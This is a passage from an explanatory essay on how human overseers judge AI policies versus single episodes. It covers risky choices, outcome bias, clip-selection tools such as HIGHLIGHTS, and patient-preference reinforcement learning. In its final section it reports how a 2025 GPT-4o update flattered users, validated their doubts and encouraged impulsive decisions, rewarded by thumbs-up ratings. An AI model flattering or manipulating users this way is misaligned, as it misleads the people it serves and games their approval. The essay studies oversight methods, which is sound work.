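| Blood condition, exact replication in 2000 | 0.0035 | 0.12 |
| Flu vaccines, 2006 | 0.0026 | 0.10 |

The vaccine study alone would be weak evidence, because it had only a 78% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The juror study is much stronger evidence. With 1,013 people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations would be nearly seven times its standard error.

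Telling an overseer to think about a thousand patients instead of one probably changes their judgement little by itself. This suggests that overseers judge consistently, but it also means that a developer can't improve a judgement just by rewording the question. If comparing policies gives better answers, the improvement has to come from what the overseer sees.

### What people do with a complete description

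The vaccine study also shows how people rank policies when they have complete information. Each card gave the distribution of results, and even printed the average on a scale where an adverse reaction scored 0, flu 50 and no flu 100. These are five of the ten options, with results per 1,000 patients:

| Option | Reactions | Flu | No flu | Average score | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
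| Vaccine F | 50 | 150 | 800 | 87.5 | 1.25 |
| Vaccine A | 50 | 250 | 700 | 82.5 | 3.38 |
| Vaccine C | 150 | 50 | 800 | 82.5 | 4.90 |
| No vaccine | 0 | 600 | 400 | 70.0 | 8.29 |
| Vaccine D | 150 | 250 | 600 | 72.5 | 9.02 |

People preferred A to C although the two had equal averages, and they ranked D last although it had a higher average than the no-vaccine option. At first sight, they do not seem to have been judging by value.

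But they may have been averaging with different numbers from those in the instructions, which described a reaction as twice as bad as flu. DeKay and colleagues fitted each person's ranks to the results and found that, on average, one more percentage point of reactions worsened an option's rank by 0.349, while one more point of people without flu improved it by 0.223. In both cases the extra people came from the flu group. Moving one percentage point of people from "no flu" to "flu" therefore worsened the rank by 0.223, and moving them from "no flu" to "reaction" worsened it by 0.223 + 0.349 = 0.572, which is 2.6 times as much.

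If a reaction is 2.6 times as bad as flu, the rankings make sense. Vaccine D then does as much harm as 640 cases of flu (250 + 150 × 2.6), compared with 600 for no vaccine, 440 for vaccine C and 380 for vaccine A. DeKay and colleagues interpret the unequal weights as a sign of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A reward function could represent the weights whether or not that interpretation is right. With three outcomes and a clear chart, people could evidently rank whole policies coherently.

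The format still mattered somewhat. When people decided for 1,000 patients, the "no vaccine" option had an average rank of 8.79 if the cards gave frequencies and 7.54 if they gave percentages. When people decided for one patient, the format made no difference. The evidence that format mattered more for groups is only suggestive, because the test fell short of significance (p = 0.092).

People were also poor at predicting the effect of a change in perspective. The undergraduates thought that the option of no vaccine would look worse to someone treating many patients, but the actual rankings did not show this. So if an overseer is confident that reading a whole batch would change their mind, that is not good evidence that it would.

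### A bet played once or a hundred times

People can judge a series of bets differently from a single bet. In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but was willing to take the same bet 100 times in a row.

A hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,500. The colleague would lose money overall only if 33 or fewer of the bets won, which has a probability of about 0.04%. But the worst possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

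Samuelson thought the colleague was inconsistent. Someone who would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth would also refuse the last of 100 bets, so a series of 100 is no better to them than a series of 99. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, and so on back to the first, so they would refuse the whole series. The argument is valid, but its premise is very strong. For example, someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth would refuse the single bet only if they owned less than $200. A person who refuses one bet out of caution has probably not considered what they would do at every level of wealth.

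Most experiments have found, as Samuelson's story suggests, that people are more willing to accept a series of bets than a single one, although some have found the opposite. The series is especially attractive when people see the distribution of its possible results. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found both patterns in 1999. They also asked university employees how they would divide their retirement savings between shares and bonds. Employees who saw a chart of one-year returns put about 40% into shares, compared with about 90% for those who saw a chart of 30-year returns. The investments were the same, so the period people judged changed the policy they chose.

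This is the best evidence that people can judge batches differently from single episodes, and perhaps better, since a retirement fund has to last for decades. The important step seems to be working out the distribution. People do this badly without help, and overseers would have to do it themselves if they were shown fifty raw episodes instead of a chart.

### Why patients are not like dollars

Medical decisions sometimes follow the same pattern as bets. In 1992, Redelmeier and Tversky found that doctors and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment with a good average result for chronic knee pain if they considered treating the same patient repeatedly instead of once. The effect mostly disappears when each repetition is a different patient, so that the good and bad results happen to different people.

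DeKay and colleagues suggest that many people are unwilling to add up results across patients the way they add up money won and lost. Any dollar can replace any other, but one patient's recovery does not compensate another for a stroke.

A chatbot's conversations are usually with different people too. A developer who averages ratings lets many slightly better answers offset a few harmful ones, and an overseer who reads the whole batch may refuse to do that. The overseer may care how results are spread across users, a preference that can't be captured by any score for single episodes. But the developer can't tell from one choice between batches whether the overseer rejected the averaging or just did it badly. To find out, the developer could show the overseer the averages and ask again. An overseer who made an arithmetic mistake will probably change their answer.

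### Judging a decision by its luck

Outcome bias is the habit of rating a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In one of their cases, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision more highly when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that the patient had died, although the odds and the reasons for operating were the same.

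A judge who doesn't know the odds can reasonably treat results as evidence, and people evaluating a chatbot are usually in that position. The mistake is to give a single result too much weight. Suppose 15% of heart patients would die without the operation, so operating is the better policy.

| Patients compared | Operating looks better | Equal | Operating looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 14% | 79% | 7% |
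| 50 of each | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| 500 of each | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 0.02% |

Among single pairs with different results, a third favour the wrong policy. Among batches of 50 with different results, only about a ninth do, so the overseer is less likely to mistake luck for good judgement. But most single pairs are ties and few batches are, so the chance of being misled by any given comparison rises from 7% to 10%. An overseer who treats 50 patients as conclusive will be wrong one time in ten, and probably more confident than after seeing a single pair.

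Batches may also fail to stop people from giving too much weight to a single outcome. Baron and Hershey's participants knew the 8% figure and still let one death affect their ratings, so one shocking conversation in a batch of 50 could easily have the same effect. A written description of the policy that gives rates and no individual stories avoids this problem, but someone has to measure the rates.

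### What a clip leaves to the imagination

Overseers who compare clips already judge the whole policy in a sense, because they have to guess what will happen after each clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take either a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it to reach its destination. A clip of the car on the cliff road can look good or alarming, depending on whether the overseer trusts the car's driving.

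Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's return with the total advantage of the clip's actions under the policy the overseer imagines. For example, suppose a risky action leads to a position from which the system can win 1 or lose 1, and a safe action gives 0. An overseer who thinks the system would win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it 69% of the time. If the system would really win only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and an overseer who knew this would prefer it 45% of the time. The two overseers see the same clips and want the same thing, but they usually prefer different actions.

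Dandekar and colleagues confirmed in a study with human participants that people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly affect their preferences, and that priming can change those beliefs. The most useful belief is usually an accurate idea of what the system will be able to do after training, rather than an assumption that it will act perfectly. In their simulations, the beliefs closest to this ideal typically produced the best policies. Assuming perfect behaviour would be right if the overseer could give unlimited error-free answers and the system could learn any policy.

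Judging policies has the advantage that a batch of complete episodes replaces much of this guesswork with evidence. But the episodes come from the current policy, so if training is going to change the system a lot, the overseer still has to guess how well the later version will drive.

### Whoever picks the episodes can steer the verdict

Nobody can watch everything a policy does, so researchers have built programs that choose what to show. In 2018, Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, which looks for moments when the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state as

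importance(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a junction where one turn leads to a ghost might have values of 500 and 100, which gives it an importance of 400. An empty corridor with values of 310 and 300 has an importance of only 10. The program shows short clips around the most important states, and one version also avoids clips that look alike. People who saw these more varied summaries were better than people who saw simpler selections at telling which of two agents played better.

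The weakness is that Q is the agent's own estimate. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous may give both turns the same value. The program would then rate the junction as unimportant and leave it out of the summary, so an overseer would miss the failure they most need to see.

In 2022, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir proposed a method designed for comparing agents. Their program runs one agent until it reaches a state where the other would act differently, then runs both from there. It prioritises the disagreements that lead to the most different results. People chose the better agent more reliably from these paired clips than from separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. For Switch and Stay, such a program would skip patients who responded to drug A, since the two policies treat them identically.

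An overseer who sees only the disagreements can't tell how common they are. Suppose two chatbots give different answers to 100 questions in 10,000. The first chatbot's answer is better by 0.1 points on 90 of these questions, and the second's is better by 0.5 points on the other ten. The first is better overall, by 9 − 5 = 4 points, but the second would win every comparison in a summary of the ten largest disagreements. A random selection of ten disagreements could mislead the overseer in the other direction. If the second chatbot's lead were 2 points on each of its ten questions, it would be better overall by 20 − 9 = 11 points, but the first would win about nine of the ten randomly selected comparisons.

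Neither selection rule is dishonest, but someone who wanted a particular verdict could choose whichever rule produced it, or pick clips by hand. If a policy gives a dangerous answer in four of 100 conversations, a five-clip summary could include all four or none. Episode comparisons have this problem too, but a badly chosen pair affects only one judgment among hundreds, while badly chosen clips can decide the whole result of a policy comparison.

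Later work gives the overseer more control. ASQ-IT, which Amitai, Guy Avni and Ofra Amir introduced in 2023, lets people describe a kind of situation and then shows them matching clips. They found that it helped people identify faulty behaviour. Overseers can use it to check for problems they suspect, but not to search for ones they haven't thought of. It would be sensible to combine these searches with a random sample, and to label every disagreement with how often its kind occurs.

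### Asking patients about outcomes

Two people with the same illness may reasonably choose different treatments, so doctors have a practical reason to learn what patients want. Statisticians who build these preferences into treatment regimes generally avoid asking patients to judge a regime. For a single choice between two treatments, Butler and colleagues (2018) used yes-or-no questionnaire answers to estimate how much each patient cared about competing outcomes, and then used Q-learning to find the best treatment for each person.

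Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to several stages, more than two treatments, and questions with more than two possible answers. They give the example of epilepsy drugs, which can prevent seizures but dull the mind. A student in a city might give up driving to keep a clear head, and then decide the opposite after moving to the suburbs. Their method therefore lets preferences change between stages. At each stage, the patient's utility is

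U = w × F + (1 − w) × S

where F is how well the treatment works, S is its score for toxicity (here, higher means fewer side effects), and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The program estimates w from the questionnaire and works backwards from the last stage, as Q-learning does. At each stage it produces a decision tree, which a doctor can read.

Suppose a strong drug scores 80 for F and 40 for S, and a mild one scores 60 and 70. The strong drug is better if

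40 + 40w > 70 − 10w

which means w above 0.6. A patient with w = 0.9 should take the strong drug, by 76 points to 61, and a patient with w = 0.3 should take the mild one, by 67 to 52. If the questionnaire can't tell which of these two kinds of patient it has, the program uses the average weight of 0.6 and scores both drugs at 64. One further question that settled the matter would raise the expected utility to (76 + 67) / 2 = 71.5. Better questions can therefore be worth as much as better drugs.

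With this division of labour, patients only have to say what matters to them. The statistical model predicts what each regime would do and does the averaging that people find difficult. One assumption behind this approach is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics and questionnaire answers, preferences are unrelated to the treatment they received and to how they would respond to each option. That could fail if patients who hate side effects stop taking their pills without telling anyone.

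More importantly, these methods don't measure whether the patient likes the resulting regime. The formula scores a regime only by a weighted sum of outcomes, so it can't account for a patient who dislikes changing drugs or wants to keep a treatment in reserve. Asking about outcomes is a good substitute for asking about policies when the designers already know which outcomes to include, but designers of a general-purpose chatbot often don't know this.

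### The update that users liked and testers doubted

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

Before the release, automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in live tests seemed to like it. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them had said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

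The live tests compared whole policies in one sense, since each user received one version and OpenAI compared the overall results. But users were judging their own conversations, where flattery is pleasant. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The tests and the training therefore both relied on user reactions that favour flattery, and testing on more users would only have made the favourable result more precise.

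The testers noticed something that users' reactions did not show, probably because the testers looked for a pattern across conversations instead of asking whether each answer pleased them. This supports the case for judging whole policies. But their verdict was hard to act on because, according to OpenAI, they had not explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

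Concluding from this one case that developers should always side with the testers would also be outcome bias. Suppose 5% of updates are seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the others. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 4 flawed ones and 19 others, so about 17% of the updates that worry them would be seriously flawed. That is too low to justify cancelling every such release, but it is more than three times the usual risk, which is enough to justify finding out what is bothering them.

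In this case, finding out could have taken little effort. If the old model flattered users in 5% of conversations and the new one in 15%, a reader would find about 10 cases in 200 conversations with the old model and 30 in 200 with the new one, a difference of more than three standard errors. But someone first had to suspect flattery and decide to count it, and the users' ratings gave them no reason to.
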